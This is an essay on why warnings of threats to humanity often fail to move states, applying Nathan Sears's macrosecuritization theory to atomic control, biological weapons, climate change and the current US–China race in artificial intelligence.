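# AI extinction warnings and the record of failed macrosecuritization

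## What macrosecuritization means and when it counts as failed

Since 2023, the heads of leading artificial intelligence companies and many prominent scientists in the field have said publicly that AI could end humanity. Scientists and campaigners issued similar warnings about the atomic bomb, biological weapons and the climate, and governments often did much less than the danger called for. Will governments respond to the warnings about AI in the same way?

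Macrosecuritization is the process by which states come to accept that something threatens the survival of all humanity, and that this justifies measures normal politics would not allow. People who warn of such threats hope to set off this process. The Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears studied such warnings in general in his doctoral dissertation, which he defended at the University of Toronto in October 2022, five months before his death (Lecavalier and Stiles, 2023). He argued that they fail when the great powers put their own national security first.

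### Securitization and its parts

In the 1990s, scholars of international relations disagreed about how broadly to define "security". The word had long meant a state's ability to defend itself by arms, and a newer generation wanted it to cover poverty, human rights and the environment as well. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, whose approach is called the "Copenhagen School" after a peace research institute in that city, responded in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. They kept the old link between security and survival but, as Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains, they asked how people come to treat a danger as a matter of security instead of asking which dangers truly are. They called this process securitization, in which an issue gains acceptance as a threat to survival that justifies measures outside normal politics.

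Securitization has five parts. A securitizing actor, usually someone with authority such as a minister, declares that a threat endangers the survival of a referent object, the thing that needs protection. The actor asks for extraordinary measures, which need an audience's acceptance. The audience then agrees or refuses.

Andrej Zwitter and de Wilde put road deaths in 56 countries at about 150,000 a year, and deaths from terrorism worldwide at an average of 5,312 a year between 1994 and 2004. Yet people rely on speed limits and seat belts to reduce road deaths. By contrast, after the 11 September 2001 attacks, the United States government (the actor) told Congress and the public (the audience) that terrorism (the threat) endangered the nation (the referent object), and was able to wage wars, conduct mass surveillance and detain people without trial (the extraordinary measures).

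Buzan and his co-authors took from the philosopher J. L. Austin the idea that some utterances do things as well as describe them, as "I do" does at a wedding. Calling something a threat to survival is a speech act of this sort, but it succeeds only if the audience accepts it. Until then, it is what they call a securitizing move.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) point out in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* that a successful securitization means the portrayal of a threat was persuasive, whether or not the threat was real. A real threat to survival can also stay in normal politics, or outside politics altogether, because no audience is willing to accept it as one.

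The Copenhagen authors were wary even of successful securitization. Measures exempt from the ordinary rules also avoid normal scrutiny, and a government can use the language of survival to excuse repression. They generally preferred to return issues to normal politics. Some critics, with climate change in mind, reply that a few dangers are grave enough to justify emergency treatment.

### Why humanity is harder to defend than a nation

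*Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (Buzan and Wæver, 2009) extended the theory to securitization on a scale above the state. The referent object may be a civilisation or a creed, such as the West, socialism or Islam, and one large threat can subsume many national conflicts, as happened in the Cold War. In extinction warnings, the referent object is all of humanity, the largest possible.

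Most securitization happens at the level of states and nations. Buzan and Wæver argue that this is because such groups easily cast one another as threats, while it is hard to find an audience for appeals on behalf of the whole international system. Unlike a nation, humanity has no government that could declare an emergency or carry out the measures, and nearly everyone who might answer an appeal on its behalf is already a citizen of a particular country.

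Loyalty is only part of the explanation. *Emergency measures*, which compares terrorism with climate change, finds that governments justified and enacted exceptional measures against terrorism but did neither against climate change. A state can do a good deal about terrorists by itself, but cutting its own emissions achieves little unless other states do the same. That difference played a role, as did immediacy and cost, but the study puts most weight on governments' ideological commitments, which shaped how they saw the costs.

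*Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (2024) offers a stranger explanation, based on ideas about time. It argues that a warning of extinction implies that humanity's time may run out, whereas the system of sovereign states rests on the assumption that time goes on indefinitely. Policymakers inside that system tend to "eternalize" the danger, coming to regard nuclear weapons or a warming climate as something humanity can live with permanently. This may well describe a real habit of mind, but because the habit is always present, it cannot easily serve as a general explanation that also covers why states have sometimes acted.

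Scholars also dispute whether anybody can speak for humanity. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) replied to an earlier article in which Sears proposed making the survival of humankind the aim of security policy. They doubted that the logic of national security could be applied so easily to humanity as a whole. The language of security developed around sovereign states, enemies and exceptions to the law. Using it at the planetary level might bring those ideas with it, and a powerful state or a small elite could present its own interests as those of the species. Sears had also recognized this problem. Belfield (2023) recalls in *Nathan Sears* that in 2020 Sears wrote that the question was "who defines 'humanity' and for what ends?" and admitted that his own work had glossed over differences to create a single humanity.

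### Humanity securitization and national securitization

Because no world government exists to accept or refuse a warning, Sears treated the great powers as the audience that matters. He defined a great power, unusually, as a state with the material capacity to destroy humanity, which left the United States, Russia and China. Extraordinary measures become possible only if these states agree that humanity faces a threat to its survival, because nobody else can supply them.

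The leaders of these states hear two competing security narratives. Humanity securitization treats the technology as the threat and humanity as what must survive, so it favors shared restraints such as a moratorium or international control. National securitization treats a rival state as the threat and the nation as what must survive, so it favors getting the technology before the rival does and having more of it. Both narratives can start from the same beliefs about the technology. In the 1940s, the atomic bomb's destructive power was an argument both for international control and for building more bombs. Sears concluded that macrosecuritization fails when fear of the rival outweighs fear of the technology.

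A key question is how far the two narratives exclude each other. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, drawing on Buzan and Wæver, hold that they can work together, although in practice they often clash. The most promising way to combine them is positive linkage, where a measure that a state takes for its own security also makes other states safer. For example, a government that contains a disease outbreak to protect its own citizens also protects neighbouring countries.

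A new missile usually leaves everyone less safe, because neighbouring states cannot tell whether it is for defence or attack and arm as a precaution. Critical Legal Thinking describes this pattern, known as the security dilemma. Calling a measure "national security" therefore settles less than Sears's scheme might suggest, and much depends on the measure itself.

Some writers deny that national security conflicts with protecting humanity. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, argues that states that neglect humanity's survival undermine their own survival, which is the core of national security. Belfield draws a similar lesson from Sears. The argument is sound, but it gives little guidance to a leader who thinks that a rival may soon gain a decisive weapon and that the common catastrophe is merely possible.

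### Threats and risks

A serious danger does not always call for emergency measures. *Securitisation and 'riskification'* (Corry, 2012) distinguishes threats, which directly cause harm, from risks, which are conditions that make harm possible. A kitchen fire is a threat, so people put it out immediately without debating it first. Old wiring is a risk that calls for inspections, a building code and patience, because the work never quite ends.

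Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells adapt a scheme by Rhinard and colleagues that sets the two framings beside normal politics:

| | Threat-based framing | Risk-based framing | Normal politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the speaker describes | Direct harm to the survival of something valued | Conditions that could lead to harm | Something that people can measure, adjust and govern |
| What the speaker asks for | Defence against the threat | Better governance and more resilience | The best trade-off with other goods |
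| What the framing justifies | Exceptional measures, including secrecy | Precaution, including safety margins | Compromise |

They count risk-based framing as a form of securitization. Corry held that it was distinct, with its own advantages and dangers, and his usage is clearer for judging whether a warning has failed. If every safety margin counts as securitization, governments securitize constantly and the word loses its meaning. For Corry, a government that adopts a risk-based framing manages a danger through precaution and regulation, without emergency powers.

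Mixing threats and risks also creates a political problem. Threats are direct and looming, while risks can be distant and uncertain, with no obvious end. Hobson and Corry worry that emergency powers aimed at mere risks would have no natural limit. They cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that some future invention may make civilisation very easy to destroy, and they think it leads toward planetary surveillance and pre-emptive policing.

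### What counts as failure

Sears defined macrosecuritization failure as a case in which someone with "a reasonable claim to speak with legitimacy" presents an issue as an existential threat to humanity and offers hope of survival through extraordinary action, but states do not respond in a way "sufficient to reduce or neutralize the danger".

That last condition is a problem. If failure means, among other things, that the danger did not shrink, then the statement that failed macrosecuritization leaves humanity in danger is true by definition, and no historical case could count for or against it. Historical cases could contradict Sears's causal claim that national securitization brings about failure, but his definition makes the contradiction hard to recognise because it combines the audience's refusal with the persistence of the danger. If governments believed a warning, took drastic steps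 and chose the wrong ones, macrosecuritization would count as failed under his definition even though the warning had persuaded them.

Ruzicka (2019), in *Failed Securitization*, complained that scholars had studied successes almost exclusively and had seldom said what a failure would look like. Failure can mean that the audience refuses the claim. Ruzicka noted that opponents may say the matter is not a security issue, that the real security issue is something else, or that other issues come first because resources are limited. A government that answers a warning about a weapon by pointing to the rival who might build it has, in effect, named a different security issue, even if it does not deny the danger.

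Ruzicka also objected to choosing cases by their outcome. A scholar who looks only at successes cannot tell what caused them, because the same causes may have been present in failed attempts. A list of only ignored warnings would have the same defect, because rivalry might have been just as strong where warnings worked. Sears avoided this by including both successes and failures, though how he sorted them is open to dispute. According to Belfield, Sears placed nuclear proliferation and nuclear winter among the dangers that the great powers had agreed to treat as existential. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* maintains that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons has succeeded. The disagreement is probably more about what counts as success than about what happened.

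Three separate questions remove most of the confusion:

1. Do the great powers say that the threat is to humanity?
2. Do they accept extraordinary measures against it?
3. Do those measures reduce the danger?

A government can accept the language of emergency without adopting emergency measures, as when it declares a climate emergency and goes on much as before. Such language is also easy to use insincerely, as Hobson and Corry feared, and a leader who speaks of humanity while asking for a national advantage has not really met the condition on words. To meet the condition on measures, a government must go beyond ordinary regulation, such as a reporting duty or a testing standard, however much good that regulation may do. A moratorium that binds the state that agrees to it would qualify.

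Danger can also fall when the answers about words and measures are both no, perhaps through positive linkage or patient risk-based regulation. Macrosecuritization has then failed but people are safer, an outcome that Sears's definition does not clearly cover. Separating these questions makes his argument one that evidence could disprove. The prediction is that great powers that see a technology mainly through their rivalry will refuse measures that bind themselves, and that the danger will persist or grow as a result.

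It is hardest to establish whether a danger has shrunk, because there are no statistics on a catastrophe that could happen only once, and its absence so far proves little. Observers can at least check whether the measures constrain those able to cause the harm, and whether anyone would notice cheating. Sears counted the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons, among the successes. Belfield questions this because the Soviet Union cheated and launched the largest biological weapons programme in history.

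## What the nuclear, biological and climate cases show

Sears's central claim is that agreement or rivalry among the great powers determines whether a warning succeeds. He built his theory on historical cases, so disputes about how to classify them affect the theory.

That claim needs further explanation, since "rivals do not cooperate" is nearly true by definition. Sears therefore tried to explain why leaders favor humanity securitization at some times and national securitization at others. He proposed three variables and applied them in detailed studies of atomic energy, biological weapons and artificial intelligence.

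### Sears's three variables

The first variable is how stable the distribution of power is. A government that has just gained a lead, or that expects a rival to overtake it, has more to lose from a shared limit than one whose position will be much the same in ten years. The second is who inside a state is trying to define the threat, what they want, and how much influence they have over decision-makers. Scientists may describe a weapon as a danger to everyone while generals describe it as protection against an enemy. The third is what political leaders themselves believe about threats, which matters because a president may reject advice that most experts accept.

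In Sears's account, macrosecuritization fails when these three conditions favor national securitization among the great powers. All three can change, so warnings could succeed under this theory.

### International control of atomic energy, 1942–1946

Many of the people who warned about the atomic bomb had helped to build it. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill to approach the Soviet Union about controls before the weapon was ready. In June 1945 a committee of scientists in Chicago, led by James Franck, predicted that a surprise attack on Japan would set off an arms race. Lewis-Jones recounts that Albert Einstein and J. Robert Oppenheimer also feared how the weapon would transform international politics.

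For some months governments seemed to listen. In January 1946 the United Nations General Assembly's first resolution set up a commission on the control of atomic energy. An American committee then proposed that an international authority control the world's uranium mines and every plant that could make material for a bomb. President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present a version of this plan, and on 14 June 1946 Baruch told the commission: "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead." His presentation is among the clearest examples of a securitizing move on humanity's behalf, because a representative of a great power described a threat to everyone and proposed a way to avert it.

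The negotiations broke down over who would give something up first. Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for cheating. The Soviet Union proposed that states ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks before they settled the details of control. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and abandon its own project while its rival was still armed under the American plan, while the Soviet proposal would have required the United States to give up its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

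All three of Sears's variables pointed towards this result. The war had destroyed German and Japanese power and given the United States a nuclear monopoly that everyone expected to end, though nobody knew when. The scientists had prestige but little say in policy, while General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, and other officials wanted to keep the American lead for as long as possible. According to *my new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, a summary of the journal article *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), Truman was "only half persuaded" of international control and Stalin "seems never even to have considered it".

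If this account of Stalin is right, the debate in Washington mattered less than it might seem, because even a more generous American offer would have needed his consent. It also means that the case cannot show which factor caused the failure. Power was shifting, the scientists were losing influence and the leaders were doubtful, and any one of these might have been enough.

The danger was also still mostly a forecast. Deudney (2024) warns in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security* that a large nuclear war might now make humanity extinct, but in mid-1946 the United States had fewer than a dozen bombs and no other country had any. The scientists were asking one government to give up a real advantage, and another to stop trying to match it, because of weapons that did not yet exist in dangerous numbers.

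### The Biological Weapons Convention, 1968–1972

Biological weapons were negotiated in calmer conditions. Scientists such as the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had spent years arguing against them in Washington, and in 1968 Britain proposed a treaty separate from the slower talks on chemical weapons. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon unilaterally gave up the American biological arsenal. The leader of a great power was using the language of humanity securitization when he warned that such weapons could cause global epidemics and damage the health of future generations. The Soviet Union accepted a separate treaty in 1971. In April 1972 states began to sign the convention, promising never to develop, make or keep biological weapons.

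By then the Soviet Union had roughly matched the American nuclear arsenal, and neither country expected to pull far ahead soon. Both governments were also trying to improve relations under the policy of détente. Few American commanders argued for keeping biological weapons, which act slowly and depend on the weather. Nixon thought that nuclear weapons already deterred an attack, and his advisers worried that biological weapons would give poorer states a cheap way to threaten the United States. All three variables were favorable, at least on the American side.

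Another, simpler explanation is that a ban protected the United States as well as everyone else (positive linkage) and required its military to give up very little. The humanity narrative may have prevailed in Washington because there were so few competing interests. If the generals had thought germ weapons were decisive, the same arguments from the same scientists might have achieved no more than Bohr's did.

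The Soviet government, by contrast, signed the convention and then enlarged its programme. Much of the work took place under Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that employed about 60,000 people at its height. Soviet scientists worked on long-range missiles that could spread disease over whole cities. The convention provided for no inspections that might have exposed the programme. *The Shortcomings of Indeterminacy in Arms Control Regimes* (2017) calls the convention "fundamentally flawed" and blames compromises that the great powers made to protect their own security.

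Haydn Belfield, a researcher on existential risk at the University of Cambridge who knew Sears, objects to counting this as a success. In *Nathan Sears*, he points out that the Soviet programme was the only one in history with a capacity close to that of nuclear weapons. The danger the treaty was supposed to remove grew for well over a decade after the signing, although the treaty did make Nixon's 1969 decision a legal obligation and germ weapons disreputable.

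Belfield's objection matters for the causal theory as well as for the tally. In 1972 the balance of power was fairly stable and relations were improving, so someone applying Sears's variables at the time would probably have predicted success. A defender of the theory can reply that Soviet leaders never really accepted the humanity narrative, so the consensus was only formal. That may be true, especially if Moscow assumed, as former Soviet officials later suggested, that the Americans were cheating too. But outsiders learned most of this long afterwards, so a theory that depends on leaders' private beliefs can explain the Soviet decision in hindsight much more easily than it could have predicted it.

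### Climate change

Climate change has no obvious enemy or weapon, so it is a useful check on how much rivalry explains. Allan (2017), in *Second Only to Nuclear War*, traces how scientists brought it to governments' attention. In 1979 an American panel estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. That estimate barely changed over the next decade, so better numbers cannot easily explain politicians' sudden interest in 1988. Allan argues that the scientists changed how they described the problem. At a conference in Toronto that year, they stressed how uncertain the future was and how bad it might be, and described the possible consequences as "second only to a global nuclear war".

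The warning helped create the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses the science for governments, and the United Nations climate convention of 1992. But it did not produce strong action, as Allan also finds. The convention set no binding limits on emissions, and the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60% above their 1990 level. Governments accepted much of the language of a common danger but dealt with climate change through ordinary diplomacy.

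Sears's theory fits this case less well. The great powers feared one another less between 1988 and 1992 than at any time since 1945, so if fear of a rival were the main obstacle, those years should have been unusually good for a climate agreement. The Soviet collapse hardly made American leaders feel threatened, though it arguably made the distribution of power unstable. The second variable fits better, since oil, coal and car companies had strong reasons to resist and good access to politicians.

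The rivalry over climate policy was economic. In 1997 the United States Senate resolved, by 95 votes to none, that the country should not join a climate treaty that left developing countries, including China, without binding commitments. Senators were worried about losing jobs and industry to competitors rather than about the nation's survival. If that counts as national securitization, so does almost any conflict of interest between states. It seems better to conclude that warnings can fail without national securitization, because the measures are expensive and each government would prefer the others to pay.

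### Why policymakers put the danger off

Yevgeny Uchaev and Artem Kvartalnov, of MGIMO University in Moscow, offer an explanation that does not depend on rivalry. Their paper, *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, introduced the idea that policymakers "eternalize" such dangers. They tested the idea on the atomic control talks of the 1940s and the climate negotiations of 1987 to 1992, and found officials inclined to think this way in both.

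Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2023), in *Is Nuclear Anarchy Sustainable?*, argue that someone who takes extinction seriously soon starts to doubt whether states can keep their full independence. Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein drew this conclusion openly in their 1955 manifesto, writing that abolishing war would require "distasteful limitations of national sovereignty". In the paper's account, officials have good reason to avoid that conclusion, because they work for sovereign states and get their authority from them. They can avoid it without denying the danger, by assuming that deterrence or gradual adaptation will keep the danger in check indefinitely.

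The 1987 ozone treaty is a difficulty for this argument because it shows that a warning about the planet's future does not always put the state system in question. Governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer without placing any new authority above sovereign states. Uchaev and Kvartalnov also consider both of their test cases failures, so the cases cannot show whether officials think differently when a warning succeeds.

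Postponement has a more ordinary cause too, which a little arithmetic makes clear. Suppose that the chance of nuclear war is 1% in any year and that the years are independent. The chance of at least one war in *n* years is then

1 − (1 − 0.01)ⁿ

which comes to about 8% over the eight years that an American president can normally serve, and to 63.4% over a century. Each leader can reasonably hope that the disaster will not happen on his or her watch, even though it will probably happen on somebody's. As *my new article on how x risky technology gets locked in* puts it, present-day citizens and leaders get most of the benefits of nuclear weapons and leave most of the expected costs to others, including future generations.

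The result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If the risk starts at 1% and shrinks by a fifth each year, the total risk over all future time is only about 5%. Uchaev and Kvartalnov doubt that the risk is either constant or steadily falling, because tension between the nuclear powers has repeatedly risen and fallen. A leader who wants to wait can therefore find a respectable model in which waiting is fairly safe.

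### Ten cases and how often warnings succeeded

Besides his detailed studies, Sears considered a wider set of ten attempts at macrosecuritization. Secondary accounts of the dissertation differ slightly on how he classified the outcomes, and the table below follows the fullest one. The right-hand column, which is not part of Sears's scheme, roughly describes what the great powers were asked to do in each case.

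| Attempt | Outcome | What it asked of the great powers |
|---|---|---|
| International control of atomic energy | Failure | Hand over the bomb and the means of making it |
| Nuclear proliferation | Full or partial success | Stop other states from getting the bomb |
| Biological weapons | Full or partial success | Give up weapons that American commanders valued little |
| Ozone hole | Full or partial success | Phase out chemicals that industry could replace |
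| Nuclear winter | Full or partial success | Accept that a large nuclear war could ruin the attacker too |
| Global warming | Failure | Burn much less coal, oil and gas |
| Prohibition of nuclear weapons | Failure | Disarm |
| Climate emergency | Failure | Cut emissions much faster |
| Biodiversity loss | Failure | Restrict farming, fishing and the use of land |
| Artificial intelligence | Failure | Limit a technology that they were competing to develop |

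Belfield lists three successes, omits ozone and treats climate change as a single case, but he offers the list only as examples.

Most of the successes required little sacrifice from the great powers. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 even protected their position, since it let five states keep nuclear weapons and called on all others to forgo them. A sceptic could say that the size of the sacrifice explains the whole table and also shapes the narratives, with leaders invoking humanity rather than the nation when restraint requires little of them. Sears's theory and this simpler one make the same prediction in nearly every row. Distinguishing between them would require a case in which great powers gave up something they considered vital because they feared for humanity.

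Belfield's second objection suggests a possible candidate, the control of anti-ballistic missiles, which are meant to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. He asks whether this is not "an excellent example of great power consensus and cooperation". In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit these defences to two sites each, and two years later to one. Each side had feared that it would have to build still more missiles to get through the other's defences. The agreement lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

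The treaty was real restraint between rivals in a central area of military power, and Sears's list looks incomplete without it. It is less clear whether it was macrosecuritization. The two governments wanted to make deterrence more stable, mainly for their own safety, and the defences of the time were expensive and easy to overwhelm. The treaty may be better evidence for positive linkage than for the power of warnings on humanity's behalf.

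#### A base rate, and how fragile it is

It is tempting to turn such a list into a probability. Leave out artificial intelligence, as the case one would like to predict, and four of the remaining nine attempts succeeded. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating from a short record how likely the next attempt is to succeed. With *s* successes in *n* attempts, the estimate is

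(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule assumes that every possible success rate is equally likely before one looks at the record. In effect, it adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so a handful of cases can't produce an estimate of 0% or 100%. For Sears's cases, it gives (4 + 1) / (9 + 2), or about 45%.

The figure moves with each decision about what to count:

| Cases and coding | Successes | Estimate |
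|---|---|---|
| Nine cases, with the outcomes above | 4 of 9 | 45% |
| Biological weapons recoded as a failure | 3 of 9 | 36% |
| Anti-ballistic missiles added as a success | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| Both of these changes | 4 of 10 | 42% |
| Only the ozone hole counted as a success | 1 of 9 | 18% |

The last row applies if Belfield's doubts about biological weapons are justified and if, as *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* concludes, no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons has succeeded. Even if everyone agreed on how to code the cases, nine would be very few. Under the rule's assumptions, four successes in nine cases give a 90% probability that the true success rate is between about 22% and 70%.

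The average may also be the wrong measure. The case of refrigerator chemicals is weak evidence of how states treat a technology that they expect to decide wars. Only two of the attempts aimed to make great powers give up a weapon that at least one of them considered decisive: atomic control in the 1940s and the later campaign to prohibit nuclear weapons. Both failed. No nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty that came out of the later campaign.

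Laplace's rule turns no successes in two cases into an estimate of 25%, but with so little data there is still a one-in-twenty chance that the true rate is above 63%. Adding non-proliferation and nuclear winter, which also concern nuclear weapons, makes it two successes in four cases and brings the estimate back up to 50%. The estimate depends on which cases are similar enough to include, and that can't be determined from the data. The smaller set does show that nobody has yet persuaded a great power to give up a weapon of this kind for humanity's sake, though it covers only one weapon and a few governments.

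All these calculations wrongly treat the cases as independent trials. Four of the nine concern nuclear weapons and three concern the atmosphere. Some exist only because an earlier attempt failed. If the great powers had put atomic energy under international control in 1946, there might have been no arsenals to prohibit and no prospect of a nuclear winter.

Campaigners also learn from one another. Allan shows that the scientists who raised the alarm about climate change in 1988 borrowed ways of describing the danger from earlier debates about nuclear winter and the ozone hole. Success in one case can therefore make a warning about the next problem more likely, or at least better prepared, even if that problem is much harder to solve.

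Relations between the great powers also affect several cases at once. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972 and the treaty on anti-ballistic missiles less than seven weeks later. Both treaties were largely products of détente, so they should not be counted as two independent successes.

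## The case that great-power rivalry will defeat AI warnings too

Artificial intelligence is one of Sears's ten cases and the last of the three he studied in detail. He dated the case from 2014 and had classed it as a failure by the time he defended his dissertation in October 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month, and in May 2023 the heads of several leading AI companies signed a joint warning about extinction. Sears reached his verdict before that warning, so his theory works as a prediction about whether it would succeed.

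### The warnings of 2014 to 2022

In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, about machines that far exceed human abilities, and the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Sears counted the attempt to macrosecuritize AI as a failure because the great powers never agreed that AI threatened humanity. In his account, they treated it mainly as a means to national supremacy.

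Official documents from those years support him. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) cites China's 2017 plan for AI, which it describes as a large step towards the country's goal of becoming a technology superpower. It also cites the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which warned in 2021 that "America's technological predominance" was under threat. The American government restricted exports of advanced chips to China in the month of Sears's defence.

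The case is still fairly weak evidence, because eight years is a short time. Chemists first warned about the ozone layer in 1974, and the treaty that protects it came thirteen years later. A scholar who judged those warnings after eight years would have called them a failure.

Many of the early AI warnings also asked for very little. An open letter that Hawking and many AI researchers signed in January 2015 called for more research on making AI safe and beneficial, which is not an extraordinary measure. Few people had proposed a moratorium, so governments had not really refused one.

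*Nathan Sears* mentions that Sears was planning to take the subject further in a paper called "Artificial Intelligence and the Tragedy of Great Power Politics". The second half of that title comes from a 2001 book by the political scientist John Mearsheimer, who argues that states compete for power even when they only want to be safe, because none can be sure what the others intend. If Mearsheimer is right, clearer warnings about AI may not change much.

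### Sears's three variables in the United States and China

Sears's three variables were the stability of the distribution of power, the influence of domestic groups and the beliefs of leaders. There is a good argument that all three now favor national securitization in both countries.

AI may shift power quickly, and neither government can tell how far. Many researchers expect AI that can do AI research to speed up its own improvement, which they call an intelligence explosion. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that superintelligence could then arrive much faster. A lead of a few months might become decisive, so the leading country would lose a great deal by accepting a shared limit, and the other would fear that a limit would keep it behind permanently.

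Such a lead would also be hard to protect. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating, warns that a capable state could steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. An American government that took this risk seriously could not relax even if it were well ahead.

AI has more kinds of domestic supporters than the atomic bomb had in 1946, because it also has investors and paying customers. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, so companies whose leaders had warned of extinction were also military suppliers. The Chinese government encourages private technology companies to work with its armed forces, and Chinese scientists who disagree with official policy have less freedom than American scientists to campaign against it.

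American leaders have often described AI as a contest. The Trump administration called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, the danger of humanity losing control of AI during such a race is less familiar to policymakers than the other risks.

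The evidence about Chinese leaders is more limited. Their 2017 plan aimed to make China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030, but a government can want a leading industry without believing that whoever wins the AI race will dominate everyone else. If Chinese officials think about AI mostly in economic terms, the third variable is less unfavorable in China than in the United States.

Even leaders who fully believed the warnings might refuse to stop racing. Suppose a catastrophe is 20% likely if both countries race, 15% likely if only one does, and close to impossible if both stop. A government that stops alone reduces the danger by five percentage points and lets its rival win. If it could rely on its rival to stop too, it would reduce the danger by almost 20 points.

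The figures are invented, but they show that Sears's theory can hold even if leaders are neither ignorant nor foolish. Each government could prefer that both stop, yet carry on because it cannot check what the other is doing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that arms control for superintelligence would be unstable.

Racing could also lead to war. *The Manhattan Trap* quotes a warning that a state falling behind might feel justified in attacking its rival's AI projects, because it would see the rival's success as a threat to its own existence. This fits Sears's prediction that national securitization will make the common danger worse.

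### Why dangerous technologies are hard to remove

Matthew Rendall's *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (*European Journal of International Relations*, January 2026) builds on Sears's work. Rendall, a lecturer at the University of Nottingham, works on nuclear deterrence and obligations to future generations. He asks how people come to adopt a technology that could destroy them and why they keep it. He describes two mechanisms, both of which can work without a rival.

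#### Disagreement while stopping is still easy

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, pointed out that a technology is easiest to control when people know least about what it will do. By the time its harms are obvious, so many people depend on it that controlling it is slow and expensive. People now call this the Collingridge dilemma.

Rendall finds the same pattern in the history of the atomic bomb. In 1945 there were no large arsenals to dismantle, but people disagreed about whether atomic weapons endangered all of humanity and whether they called for extraordinary measures. By the time the danger was widely accepted, the great powers had organized their armed forces and alliances around nuclear weapons.

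Nuclear deterrence also eventually came to seem normal. Lewis-Jones argues in *The Competing Securitisation Moves of Nuclear Deterrence and Humanity’s Survival* that governments present deterrence as a source of security, while people who propose disarmament look utopian. Campaigners must then show both that the weapons are dangerous and that the world could manage without them.

AI seems to be following a similar course. In 2014 a few governments could have restricted research on advanced AI without giving up much, but the danger was still mostly speculative. The systems that later made the warnings more believable also attracted customers and military buyers, so each advance that persuades more people of the danger also gives others a stronger reason to keep developing AI.

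This kind of lock-in tends to happen, but it is not inevitable. Governments phased out ozone-destroying chemicals after companies had put them in refrigerators and spray cans worldwide, though those chemicals were replaceable. *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, likewise concludes that strong social norms can sometimes restrain valuable technologies.

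#### A small risk each year

Rendall's second mechanism begins with the common belief that nuclear weapons make major wars rarer but far more destructive. Rendall (2022), in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, thinks the yearly risk of nuclear war is probably closer to one in a hundred than one in a million. A 1% yearly risk adds up to about 63% over a century, but in any one year there is a 99% chance that nothing will happen, so almost any other problem looks more urgent.

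Rendall (2007) argues in *Nuclear weapons and intergenerational exploitation* that each generation may still get a good bargain from deterrence, which gives people now "a better chance of dying in bed" and leaves later generations to deal with the consequences.

Some rough figures show when the bargain works. By Rendall's count, great powers have fought about two wars a century in modern times. Suppose nuclear weapons prevent all of these wars but carry a 0.1% yearly risk of nuclear war. People who count only their own losses then exchange two ordinary wars a century for about a 10% chance of a nuclear one. They benefit unless a nuclear war would be more than 20 times as bad as an ordinary war. But over a thousand years, the chance of at least one nuclear war is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

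At a yearly risk of 1%, the same people trade two ordinary wars a century for one nuclear war. That leaves them worse off if the nuclear war is more than twice as bad as an ordinary one, as it very likely would be. So the selfish case for deterrence needs a yearly risk well below 1%. If the risk is as high as 1%, people who accept it are making a mistake even by selfish standards.

Rendall doesn't claim that most people calculate this way. He thinks people put the risk of nuclear war aside because they don't expect war tomorrow and see no easy way to prevent it. He describes a 1980s survey of University of New Hampshire students, in which 44% put the chance of nuclear war before 2000 at 50% or more, but only 12% were involved in anything directly related to the arms race. Politicians are also tempted to put the risk aside, since they get little credit for a disaster that doesn't happen.

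### The ladder in the dark

Rendall extends the argument to AI with an image from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In it, AI companies climb a ladder in the dark. They get five times as much money at each rung except the top one, where the ladder explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung is the top.

Let *h* be the chance that the next rung is the deadly one. A company that has *W* dollars and cares only about its average return compares *W* with

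(1 − *h*) × 5*W*

and keeps climbing as long as *h* is below 80%. Few people would knowingly accept such odds with their own lives, but the temptation is strong even at a much lower risk. If the chance of disaster is 5% at every rung, one more step may seem reasonable. Ten such steps carry a risk of 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

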